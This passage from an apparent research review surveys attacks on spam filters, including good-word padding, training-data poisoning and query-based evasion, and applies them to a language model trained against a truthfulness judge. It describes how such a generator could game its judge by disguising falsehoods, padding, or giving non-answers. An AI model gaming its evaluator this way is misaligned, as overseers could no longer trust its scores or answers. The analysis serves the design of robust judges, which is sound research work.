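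This result is strong but applies to a narrow situation. The spammers attacked once and the filters were retrained once, and nobody then searched the retrained filters for new good words. The attacks in the retraining set and the final test also used good words from the same lists. Lowd and Meek picked the number of duplicates that gave the best results on test data, which may make the result look better than it is. They assume "(and hope!)" that a filter's operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

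Later work supports both the result and the reservation. *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack* (Webb, Chitti and Pu, 2006) used about a million messages and mixed spam with pieces of legitimate mail. According to the summary in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008), the accuracy of four filters fell from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75% on the mixed messages, and improved after the filters were trained on examples of them. Jorgensen and colleagues' own tests also found that such training helped. Adding 10 good words to half of the spam in the training set undid much of the damage from adding as many as 500 to spam in the test set. When the training spam contained 30 or more, added good words began to make the test spam easier to detect. But they stress that the training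 works only when new attacks use the same words as the old ones.

Retraining on padded spam can also make a filter block legitimate mail, which Brunton took to be one aim of litspam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. A truthfulness judge retrained on padded falsehoods could similarly learn to distrust the accurate sentences used as padding.

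### Doubts about the attack in practice

Some people doubted that good words would beat a real filter, and one of the disputed results came from Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam message, an advertisement for a spyware remover, producing 1,000 variants at each length. They ran the variants through two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes.

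CRM114 blocked every variant. Common English words tended to raise its spam score, possibly because it scored sequences of words as well as single ones. SpamBayes classed 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate when 100 common words were added, and the rest as unsure. With 200 common words, it passed all of them. Random dictionary words also worked, but it took 400 of them to get 858 variants through. With 50 words, SpamBayes classed 984 variants as unsure and passed none, although later papers sometimes cite 50 words as enough to beat it. Adding the original advertisement to the training data only reduced the number of variants that passed with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

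Developers of SpamBayes objected to the test. Meyer pointed out that the advertisement had almost no header information, which the filter normally uses, and that the spam and legitimate training messages came from different collections. He then reran the test and posted the results to the developers' mailing list (Meyer 2004, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*). With similar public data, the filter did even worse at 50 words, letting 319 variants through. When he trained it on his own mail instead, no variant passed at any word count under any of three training methods, but many were still classified as "unsure", in one case 903 out of 1,000.

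That is consistent with Graham's argument for personal filters. It also limits what a test on public data can show about a filter in use. This limit applies less to the Hotmail experiment, because its filters really were shared and its mail came from the service's own users, though the attack was still simulated.

Graham-Cumming had tested a personal filter by adding random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the variants got through. He then gave the attacker feedback through a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when somebody opens the message. A second learning filter used this feedback to identify which words helped. After sending 10,000 messages to his own address, he had a small set of words that would get spam past his filter.

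The words were peculiar to Graham-Cumming and included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Someone replying in the discussion thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that he had once stayed at a Marriott there for a conference. But a person's characteristic words were easier to discover than Paul Graham had supposed. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had also looked at the uncommon words near his email address on the web, and that his filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. A program that harvested addresses could have collected those words at the same time, at least for people who publish as much as he did.

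In 2006 Graham-Cumming reviewed the published attacks and judged them "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Sending ten thousand messages to attack one inbox is wildly impractical. His own new attack, which diluted the filter's spam vocabulary with nonsense words, needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. He recommended retraining filters regularly. He also recommended turning off remote images and suppressing delivery-failure reports, because attacks that rely on feedback fail once the feedback stops.

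This was sensible for email, but his first remedy cannot be used when training a generator against a judge, because the purpose of the training loop is to return the judge's score to the generator. His point about the effort an attack takes does not apply either, because the generator attacks only one judge and can reuse whatever it finds on every later question.

### Filters designed to resist added words

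A designer can try to stop good words from cancelling bad ones. Jorgensen and colleagues did this by dividing each message into parts and training the filter to call the message spam if any part is spam, a method called multiple-instance learning. Their most successful version sorted a message's words into three groups: typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral. In the mortgage example, "refinance" and "mortgage" would go into one group and "agenda" into another, so good words would not dilute the group that contains the pitch, no matter how many the spammer added.

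The researchers tested the idea on 36,674 messages from a public collection, training on one period and testing on the next. In the main attack, half of the spam received up to 500 words from a general list of good words. For this attack, they set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. In a harsher attack, the attacker knew the training data and the filter's features, and added every useful good word to all the spam. The table shows the share of spam caught.

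| Filter | No attack | 500 good words in half of the spam | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Message cut into two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |

A filter that caught all of the untouched spam and none of the attacked spam would score about 50% in the middle column. Sorting the words by type prevented most of that loss but did about two percentage points worse on ordinary mail. Cutting messages in half was less effective, and its success depended on where the spammer put the good words. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered them through the pitch instead of appending them, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%.

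In the test shown in the last column, the three-group filter still caught 74.3% of the spam, but nearly a quarter of the messages it blocked were now legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter in that test defeated for practical purposes.

A more drastic design ignores good words completely. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) first confirmed that an attacker who can read a filter's weights needs to add very few words. On two public collections, 7 and 4 added words got every spam message past a logistic regression filter. They then retrained the filters with no negative weights, so that a word could count towards spam or not at all, and this stopped the attack entirely. Accuracy on ordinary mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second. Jorgensen and colleagues had seen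 a similar loss when they trained logistic regression on spam words alone. Their filter was immune to the attack but caught at most 72% of spam.

The equivalent truthfulness judge would count signs of falsehood and give no credit for signs of truth. Padding a text could not improve its score, but leaving things out could, and an empty text would be safest. Spammers cannot exploit this because they have a pitch to deliver, but a generator can. A judge built this way would therefore resist padding but encourage the generator to say less.

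In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tested good-word attacks on GPT-2 and BERT, two small, old language models that process words in order instead of summing their weights. They chose the good words by attacking a conventional classifier. The words got all of the spam through when placed at the start of a message and 27 to 53% through when placed after the first sentence, but usually made little difference at the end. Tang and Li attribute this to the influence of early context on how the models process the rest. A simpler explanation is that their filters read only the first 32 tokens, so words at the front pushed the spam text out of the input. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether such models resist good words when they can process the whole message.

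When adding words no longer helps, a spammer has to change the pitch itself. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007) used a thesaurus to automatically replace suspicious words in 100 spam messages with less suspicious synonyms. The number that got past DSPAM, a filter that relies heavily on word statistics, rose from 25 to as many as 56. Against Gmail it rose only from 15 to 23, and against SpamAssassin from 25 to 32. The substitutions made the prose worse, for example by replacing "go" with "locomote", a mistake that a current language model would not make.

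Good-word attacks badly affected SpamAssassin's learned component, cutting the share of messages that received its highest spam score from 30% to 2%. The filter as a whole held up because it also checked links against a list of known spam sites, and a single listed link could be enough to block a message. Rewording the message did not change where the link led. A claim-checking pipeline has a similar advantage over a judge that reads only the text, since rewording a false claim does not create evidence for it.

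## How filters lose accuracy and what keeps them working

A spam filter can lose accuracy because the subjects people write about change and because spammers react to the filter. Developers who train a generator against a truthfulness judge can keep the mix of topics steady, since they choose the training questions, but the generator's answers will still change because training is meant to change them. Decay in spam filters is therefore informative about judges mainly where spammers' reactions caused it.

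### Changes in topic and volume

Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), measured how much spam varies from week to week. He searched the spam that one recipient had archived during 2002 for bursts of particular words. A word counted as bursting if it appeared more than four times in a week and its frequency differed from its yearly average by a statistically significant amount.

Words such as "free" and "click" kept returning throughout the year. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" spiked together in week 18, during a wave of messages asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank, and "Christmas" spiked late in the year. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men so heavily that the *New York Times* covered the campaign. The campaign soon ended, and words specific to it lost most of their usefulness for filtering.

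The ratio of spam to legitimate mail changed too. In one user's mail over a month, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. A naive Bayes filter includes this base rate in every message's score, and a move from 32% to 90% raises the log-odds of spam by about 3, as much as the word "money" did in the earlier example. A filter that keeps the old base rate will be wrong by that amount on every message, even if the wording of spam stays the same.

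The main subject of spam also changes over longer periods. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) sorted 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 into ten topics, using software that groups words by how often they occur together. Business offers were the most common topic until 2004. The leading topic then changed more often, from software and adult products to medicines and notices about the recipient's account. Learning filters were spreading by 2004, so spammers may have changed products partly because filters had learned the old vocabulary. They may also have run out of customers, and topic counts cannot separate the two explanations.

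### Disguises that died out and disguises that lasted

Spammers' reactions to filters are easier to identify in disguises, which have little purpose except to get past a filter. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) gives two examples from Hotmail. In 2003, spammers replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes in 5% of spam. Filters could detect this easily because honest senders rarely do it, and by 2004 the share was 0%. Spammers could split words with HTML comments and other tags in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam using that trick rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

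Pu and Webb tracked hundreds of such features in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They ran SpamAssassin, whose hand-written rules each test for one feature of a message, on about three years of spam from a public archive, which averaged 38,889 messages a month. They called a feature extinct if it almost disappeared, co-existent if it persisted even though the filter detected it, and complex if it fluctuated or mixed the two patterns.

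Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis in *Spam Construction Trends* on 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007. The messages came from one mail server and a system that served about 3,000 school users.

| Trend | Share of rules, Pu and Webb | Share of rules, Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existent | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

The close agreement on extinction may be partly accidental. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the rules, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also counts features that never appeared as extinct. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, which shared only about half of their rules. Still, both found that many features disappeared while a substantial minority persisted even though filters tested for them.

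To find out whether filters caused the disappearances, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), ran each of six releases of the SpamAssassin filter, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 messages collected between March 1998 and February 2010. The messages came from spam traps, which are addresses set up to attract spam. The researchers used only SpamAssassin's content rules because they could not reconstruct old blacklists.

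In every release except the newest, the new rules matched fewer messages after the release came out. The January 2007 release matched more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the most of the six, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The table shows how some individual features changed.

| Feature (year of the rule) | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID (2003) | 23% | 1% |
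| Subject line all in capitals (2002) | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line (2003) | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named after a dynamic internet address (2004) | 1% | 7% |

Calais Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers notice when a filter detects a trick and then use that trick less. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. Developers write rules for the spam they are seeing at the time, so a trick that was only briefly popular would decline after its rule appeared, whether or not spammers reacted to the filter.

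SpamAssassin's rules against HTML disguises also cannot have started the decline in their use, because spammers began to abandon the disguises at the end of 2003 and the rules arrived in June 2004. Other filters might have started it, since POPFile was already deleting HTML comments in January 2003. Increases are just as hard to interpret. The last feature in the table may have spread because spammers were moving to botnets of home computers, which often have dynamic addresses.

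Hotmail provides better evidence that spammers react to filters. Some of its new filtering techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that spammers had adapted within a week of the techniques being deployed. Ordinary changes of topic would not keep coinciding with the release of a new filter.

Many other spammers hardly reacted. When Calais Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which filter releases caught them, 41% of the spam fell into a group that even the oldest release caught more than half the time. Another 36% got past most of the early releases, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught at least 99% of it. Spammers kept sending this second group of messages, which still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the period. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old mailing software or did not know the newer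 tricks.

These slow senders make a filter's average performance look better and keep its old rules useful. A judge in a training loop evaluates a single generator, and each update can change how that generator answers every question.

### How fast spam changes

Terry Sullivan, a member of the Anti-Spam Research Group, thought that rapid change in spam was a myth. In the group's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), he reported on about 2,500 spam messages collected over two and a half years. Spam did change, he wrote, "but *very* slowly", with long stable periods between shifts. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, he reduced the messages' SpamAssassin features to two composite measures that together preserved 86% of the information. The measure that stayed constant over time held 70%, and the one that changed held 16%.

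Sullivan's sample was small, and even if his result is right, filters could still decay quickly, because a spammer can get a message past a filter without changing most of it. In the mortgage example, adding three words was enough, and the pitch stayed the same.

A later experiment gives little indication of how long a real filter would last, although its results appear to support Sullivan. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year's spam and tested it on the other years. The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001, but those trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 remained accurate throughout. However, all the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, and dated from around 2000 and 2001. A filter could therefore score well in any year by recognizing Enron's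 mail, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimacy.

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that in tests of old and new learning filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. They also report that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. Both findings can be true if spam keeps changing without becoming harder to recognize, so that a learning method remains effective as long as it gets fresh examples. The researchers were unsure whether spammers were making progress or merely rotating among techniques.

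SpamAssassin's 2009 release dropped 253 rules. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 release matched best began to rise. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had returned to a tactic the newer release detected poorly, and they suggest combining old and new filters.

### Labels and retraining

Microsoft trained its first learning filter on mail that 20 users had received and labelled, then went many months without updating it. That was adequate while spam changed little. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

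This works because recipients can usually tell at a glance whether they wanted a message. Their labels are most useful for spam that got through, since those messages contain the features the filter misses. But labels sometimes arrive late. The spam track at TREC, a US-government-supported conference for testing text-retrieval systems, originally gave each filter the correct answer immediately after every message. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, calls this the behaviour of an idealized user and describes a new test with delayed feedback.

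Operators must also decide how much old mail to keep in the training set. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda went beyond Lowd and Meek's single round by simulating repeated rounds in which a spammer with full knowledge of the filter altered messages and the filter then retrained. When the spammer removed incriminating words, the filters that kept the altered messages from every earlier round did best. When the spammer added good words, all the filters that kept their earlier training mail did about equally well, while those trained only on the latest batch did poorly. The simulation used the same Enron mail and gave each change of wording a random penalty, so its ranking of the filters is more credible than its exact accuracy figures. That ranking is consistent with the advice to keep old filters in use.

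### Evidence outside the text

A spammer can reword a message for almost nothing but still has to send it from an internet address, which a blacklist can block. In 2007, operators updated most blacklists hourly, and some spammers would send tens of millions of messages from an address before the block took effect, then switch to another. Spammers could also rent infected computers, in at least one case for $3 a month each. They could therefore evade blacklists too, but doing so took money and effort.

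Authentication checks whether a message came from the internet domain it names, not whether the sender is honest. When SenderID, an early authentication system, appeared in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because they could register their own domains and authenticate those. Authentication is useful because it lets mail providers give each domain a reputation and stop spammers from borrowing another domain's reputation.

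Recipients' complaints now affect senders directly. According to the email vendor Suped, Gmail advises bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%. In November 2025 Gmail began enforcing its bulk-sender requirements more strictly, with penalties that include rejecting mail. Better wording helps a bulk sender only if it also reduces complaints.

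Mail providers also use language models to filter messages and review user reports. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) reports that one such model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user-reported messages a day.

### Spam written by language models

Graham expected that most spammers would need AI to rewrite their pitches, and they now have it. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected. They calibrated detectors of model-written text on emails sent before ChatGPT's launch, when almost no sender could have used a language model. By their conservative estimate, models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. The figure for business email compromise,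 in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier, was 14%.

Attackers used language models to polish their messages and to write many versions of the same one. The models make fluent variants easy to produce. But Barracuda had caught every message in the sample, so the study cannot show whether model-written spam gets through more often.

Phishing emails written by language models do leave fewer clues in their language. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared phishing emails that language models wrote from people's social media posts with real phishing emails from an industry collection. Language models acting as graders judged the language natural in all the emails from GPT and Claude models, but in only 51% of the real ones. For personalization, the generated emails scored 75 to 92%, against 8.6% for the real ones. The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to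 the personal information rather than to fluency alone. These ratings measure how convincing the emails look, not whether a filter would stop them.

Independent tests suggest that the best commercial filters still work well. Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested email security products in the second quarter of 2026 for *VBSpam email security comparative review* and observed that threats are increasingly hidden behind ordinary business workflows. In Virus Bulletin's results for that test, Bitdefender's product caught 99.982% of spam without blocking any legitimate mail. Half of the products took part privately and their results were not published, so the public scores may overstate how well the industry is doing.

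A filter's accuracy can also fall within months. In Virus Bulletin's December 2025 review, a product from the company Coro caught 99.758% of spam, missing about one spam message in 400. In the March 2026 review, it caught 92.759%, missing about one in 14. A new kind of spam could explain the drop, but so could a faulty update or a change of settings.

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If 0.1% of spam got through, users would still receive around 14 million spam messages a day. Neither Google's figure nor the product tests measure the text classifier alone, because these systems can also use information about senders, links and attachments. They are therefore weak evidence that a judge that sees only the text could withstand a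 capable writer trying to fool it.

### Poisoned training data

Retraining has its own weakness because spammers write much of the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) considered an organization that periodically retrains SpamBayes on all the mail its staff receive. An attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words, and the staff correctly label them as spam. Retraining on these messages makes the filter block legitimate mail, which Brunton thought was the purpose of some litspam.

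In the main test, which used 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when 1% of the training messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet. Most people would stop using such a filter and would then receive all the spam. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% figure understates the size of the attack. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

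In a more selective attack, the attacker tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Sending 300 messages to a user with 5,000 messages in the training set changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in each target.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that checks each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message, and rejects the message if including it causes too many errors on legitimate mail. In a preliminary test, it identified every dictionary attack without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the selective attack, because that attack harms a message that has not arrived yet. Another defence reset the filter's thresholds after each training round. This stopped the filter from classing legitimate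 mail as spam, but the filter then classed almost all the spam as "unsure".

### Which of these supports a truthfulness judge has

Of the things that keep spam filters accurate, the supply of labels is the hardest to reproduce for truthfulness judges. Email recipients know whether they wanted a message, but people who ask a model a question often do not know the answer, so they cannot reliably report false ones. They are least likely to report the most convincing falsehoods. Developers therefore have to pay people to check answers, which is slow, or use another model, whose mistakes the judge may then learn.

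Judges are easier to retrain than spam filters in one respect, because a developer can pause the generator during the update and a mail provider cannot pause spammers. The developer can then inspect everything the generator has written, retrain the judge on the latest answers, and label a sample of the answers that scored well, where evasion would show up. Keeping the false answers from earlier rounds is easy, and the spam evidence suggests that discarding them could let old evasions work again. But the pauses may have to be frequent, because a generator changes after every batch of answers, while Hotmail's spammers needed up to a week to adapt to a new technique.

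Deliberate poisoning is a smaller danger for a judge than for a spam filter, as long as training doesn't reward the generator for corrupting future judges. A judge could still learn by accident to distrust accurate padding if developers label whole answers instead of individual claims.

Sender reputation has no useful counterpart in judging a model's answers, because they all come from the same generator. The closest substitute is evidence the generator cannot rewrite, such as web pages retrieved to check a claim, but these help only with claims that a search can settle. A probe also uses information outside the text, because it reads the generator's activations, but training can change those along with the answers, without an expense comparable to what a spammer pays for a new address.

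## Formal models of evasion and their predictions for training

Rewording a spam message is much easier for a spammer than finding a new sending address. Game-theoretic models of spam filtering start from this difference. They assign a value to getting a message through and a penalty to each change, then calculate which changes are worth making. The same calculation applies to a generator, although its penalties have different sources.

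### The adversarial classification game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains when it labels a message correctly and loses when it labels one wrongly. Adversary gains when a spam message passes but loses something for each feature it changes, and these losses add up.

Suppose a naive Bayes filter blocks a message because its log-odds of being spam exceed the filter's threshold. Each change the spammer could make closes part of that gap at some cost. The spammer needs the lowest-cost set of changes that closes the whole gap, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it if it costs less than the gain from getting the message through, and otherwise leaves the message alone.

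The mortgage pitch from the good-word example had a gap of 4.1. If each added word costs 1 and no stronger good words exist, the cheapest camouflage is to add "agenda", "attached" and "Thursday", at a total cost of 3. A spammer will add them if a delivered message earns 20, but not if it earns 2. When some changes cost more than others, finding the cheapest set can be computationally hard, but Dalvi and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates it as closely as required.

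In this model, the filter's best reply to a spammer who plays this way uses the chance that an incoming message began as a different spam message. The filter computes that chance by adding up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose minimum-cost camouflage is the message it received. A message with just enough good words to pass becomes suspicious, because a spammer who minimizes costs would stop there.

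Dalvi and colleagues tested both players on the linguistics mailing-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced. In one variant, the spammer instead lost 0.1 points for each character in an added word. The table shows how many of the collection's 481 spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

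| Attack | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that anticipates the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter that anticipated the attack also blocked fewer legitimate messages, at most one compared with two for the ordinary filter. This was partly because the attacking spammer rarely sent unaltered spam, so a message that looked like unaltered spam was more likely to be legitimate.

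This near-complete recovery depends on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer knows the filter's weights. The spammer believes the filter is ordinary naive Bayes, while the new filter knows which algorithm the spammer uses. Nobody has tampered with the training mail. A spammer who knew about the new filter would choose a different disguise, and Dalvi and colleagues leave the best choice as an open problem.

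They did try a simplified repeated game, in which the spammer kept adding words and both sides kept adapting. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round of messages. Once the spammer had used a set of good words, the next filter no longer counted them as good, so the spammer switched to others. The filter after that was trained on spam without the first set, so it counted the first set as good again. Training on the older messages as well, which the retraining simulations in the previous section supported, might have broken the cycle.

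A contest of this kind can settle if disguise is penalized heavily enough. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton simulated a spammer who chooses how to transform spam and a filter that then responds optimally. The spammer earned 1 for each undetected message, minus a deduction for how far it had been moved from its original form. When the filter's two kinds of error were weighted equally, a spammer who changed nothing earned an average of 0.193 per message. With no deduction for changes, the average rose to 0.495. With a deduction of 0.2 per unit of change, the spammer could earn at most about 0.204, hardly more than by changing nothing. Each simulated message was just six random numbers, so only the pattern carries over. That pattern fits the contrast between easily changed words and expensive addresses, which Kantarcioglu and colleagues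 also draw.

### Finding a cheap disguise by testing

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a companion to their good-word experiments, returns to the attacker who does not know the filter's weights and learns only which test messages pass. The attacker now aims to find a disguise that changes the message little, which requires much less than fully reconstructing the filter.

Against a linear filter with continuous features, the disguise that weakens the attacker's message least changes a single feature, the one with the most weight relative to how much changing it weakens the message. The attacker can estimate each weight by changing that feature until the filter's verdict flips. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets as close to the best disguise as the attacker likes, and that the number of tests it needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

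Words are harder because a message either contains a word or does not. Lowd and Meek prove that merely determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is computationally intractable in general. Yet if all changes cost the same, the attacker can still guarantee a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum. The procedure starts from a legitimate message that passes, treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam, and brings it back step by step:

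1. Undo any single change that the message does not need in order to pass.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change, if the message still passes.
3. Stop when neither step works.

The proof depends on the second step. If some other disguise needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would have to lower the spam score by more than two of the current changes combined. The attacker would already have replaced those two changes with that one.

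An attacker choosing from 23,000 dictionary words made a median of 23 changes to get spam past the Hotmail naive Bayes filter and 10 to get it past the logistic regression filter. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and none used over 50% more. Finding them took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words reduced those medians to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguises needed a few more changes. These results exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the filter's classification, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against logistic regression.

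*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the guarantee to filters for which either the blocked or the accepted messages form a convex region, one without dents or holes. A judge built from a language model is unlikely to have such a simple boundary, so neither result guarantees an easy way to evade it. But as with spam filters, hiding how a judge works offers little protection if the other side can keep testing it.

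### Gaming and improvement

In the games so far, a disguised spam message is still spam, but other situations are less clear-cut. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who want a favourable decision. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, sees it and may change some features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The paper gives the example of a school that admits children by the number of books at home, which is a good predictor of success. Once parents know the rule, they can buy books that nobody reads.

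For a broad class of cost functions, Jury's best reply is to raise the threshold for acceptance. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and parents will buy up to 20 more to get a child in. The school should require 70, because only families who started with at least 50 can reach that number.

Hardt and colleagues applied the idea to 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them labelled as spam. They treated removing a web address or telephone number, which a spammer needs, as difficult and adding words as easy. A classifier trained under these assumptions outperformed a standard linear classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumptions were partly wrong.

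Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against what Contestant was like before any changes, so no change can count as real progress. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that evaluators often want people to change. In their example, studying raises both a student's test score and homework score, while cheating on the test raises only the test score and copying homework answers raises only the homework score.

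Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points each to a student's test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. Each shortcut raises its own score faster than studying does, but matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 of copying, so a student who needs both scores does better to study. The teacher still has to balance the two scores, because if they rise in proportion to effort and the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, cheating again raises the grade fastest. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can get the student to study.

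A true answer may satisfy a text classifier, a claim-checking pipeline and a probe at once, while a false one may need a different trick for each. Combining judges could therefore make telling the truth the easiest option, even if each judge is easy to fool on its own. The benefit disappears if one trick fools all of them, as a vague answer might.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement in causal terms. Gaming changes the classifier's verdict but not the true label, while improvement changes both. Their example is an employer who favours programmers with many open-source contributions. This preference encourages skill if contributing makes people better programmers. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions can raise an applicant's rating without adding any skill. Miller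 and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the label.

They also show that a classifier can encourage improvement without using any causal feature, if changing the cause takes little enough effort compared with faking the symptom. This result gives reason for hope about claim-checking. Support on the web does not make a claim true, but a generator can often gain that support only by changing the claim. A text-only judge that favours negation gives a much weaker incentive to improve.

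### When disguise, truth or withdrawal pays

In an invented example, a generator's usual answer to a question is false. Passing the judge earns 10 points of reward. Disguising the falsehood subtracts 2 points, giving the true answer subtracts 4, and withdrawal subtracts 3 because it lowers a separate reward for helpfulness. The net value of each response is 10 times its chance of passing, minus its deduction.

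| Response | Cost | Weak judge | Better judge | Better judge that marks down non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged falsehood | 0 | 20% pass, net 2 | 5% pass, net 0.5 | 5% pass, net 0.5 |
| Disguise | 2 | 90% pass, net 7 | 40% pass, net 2 | 40% pass, net 2 |
| Withdrawal | 3 | 90% pass, net 6 | 90% pass, net 6 | 60% pass, net 3 |
| Truth | 4 | 90% pass, net 5 | 90% pass, net 5 | 90% pass, net 5 |

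Disguise scores highest against the weak judge. The better judge catches most disguises, but the generator then scores highest by giving non-answers. Truthful answers score highest only when the judge also marks down non-answers. With these numbers, disguise stops being the best strategy once fewer than 80% of disguises pass, and truthful answers then score higher than non-answers once fewer than 80% of non-answers pass.

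Telling the truth subtracts more points on some questions than on others. If the generator nearly always knows the answer, truth might subtract 1 point and would score best even against the weak judge. If it seldom knows, truth might subtract 9. Withdrawal then scores best against both of the better judges, which is the right outcome for a question the generator cannot answer.

The size of the reward also matters. If 75% of disguises passed, disguise would beat truth by 5.5 to 5 when passing is worth 10, but truth would win by 14 to 13 when passing is worth 20. A larger reward makes differences in pass rates matter more relative to the costs. This helps only if the judge passes true answers more often than disguised ones. If it passes disguised answers more often, a larger reward makes evasion more attractive.

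Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward as a game in which the designer moves first and the language model responds. In their example, the starting model gives the worse of two answers 90% of the time, and the answers are worth 1 and 2 to the user. If the rewards equal those values and the KL penalty is β = 1, the trained model still gives the worse answer 77% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 reduce that to 31%. An accurate judge can therefore leave a habitual falsehood in place if its scores are too close together. But Wang and colleagues assume that the designer knows which answer is better. If the judge is faulty, widening the gap between its scores also amplifies its mistakes.

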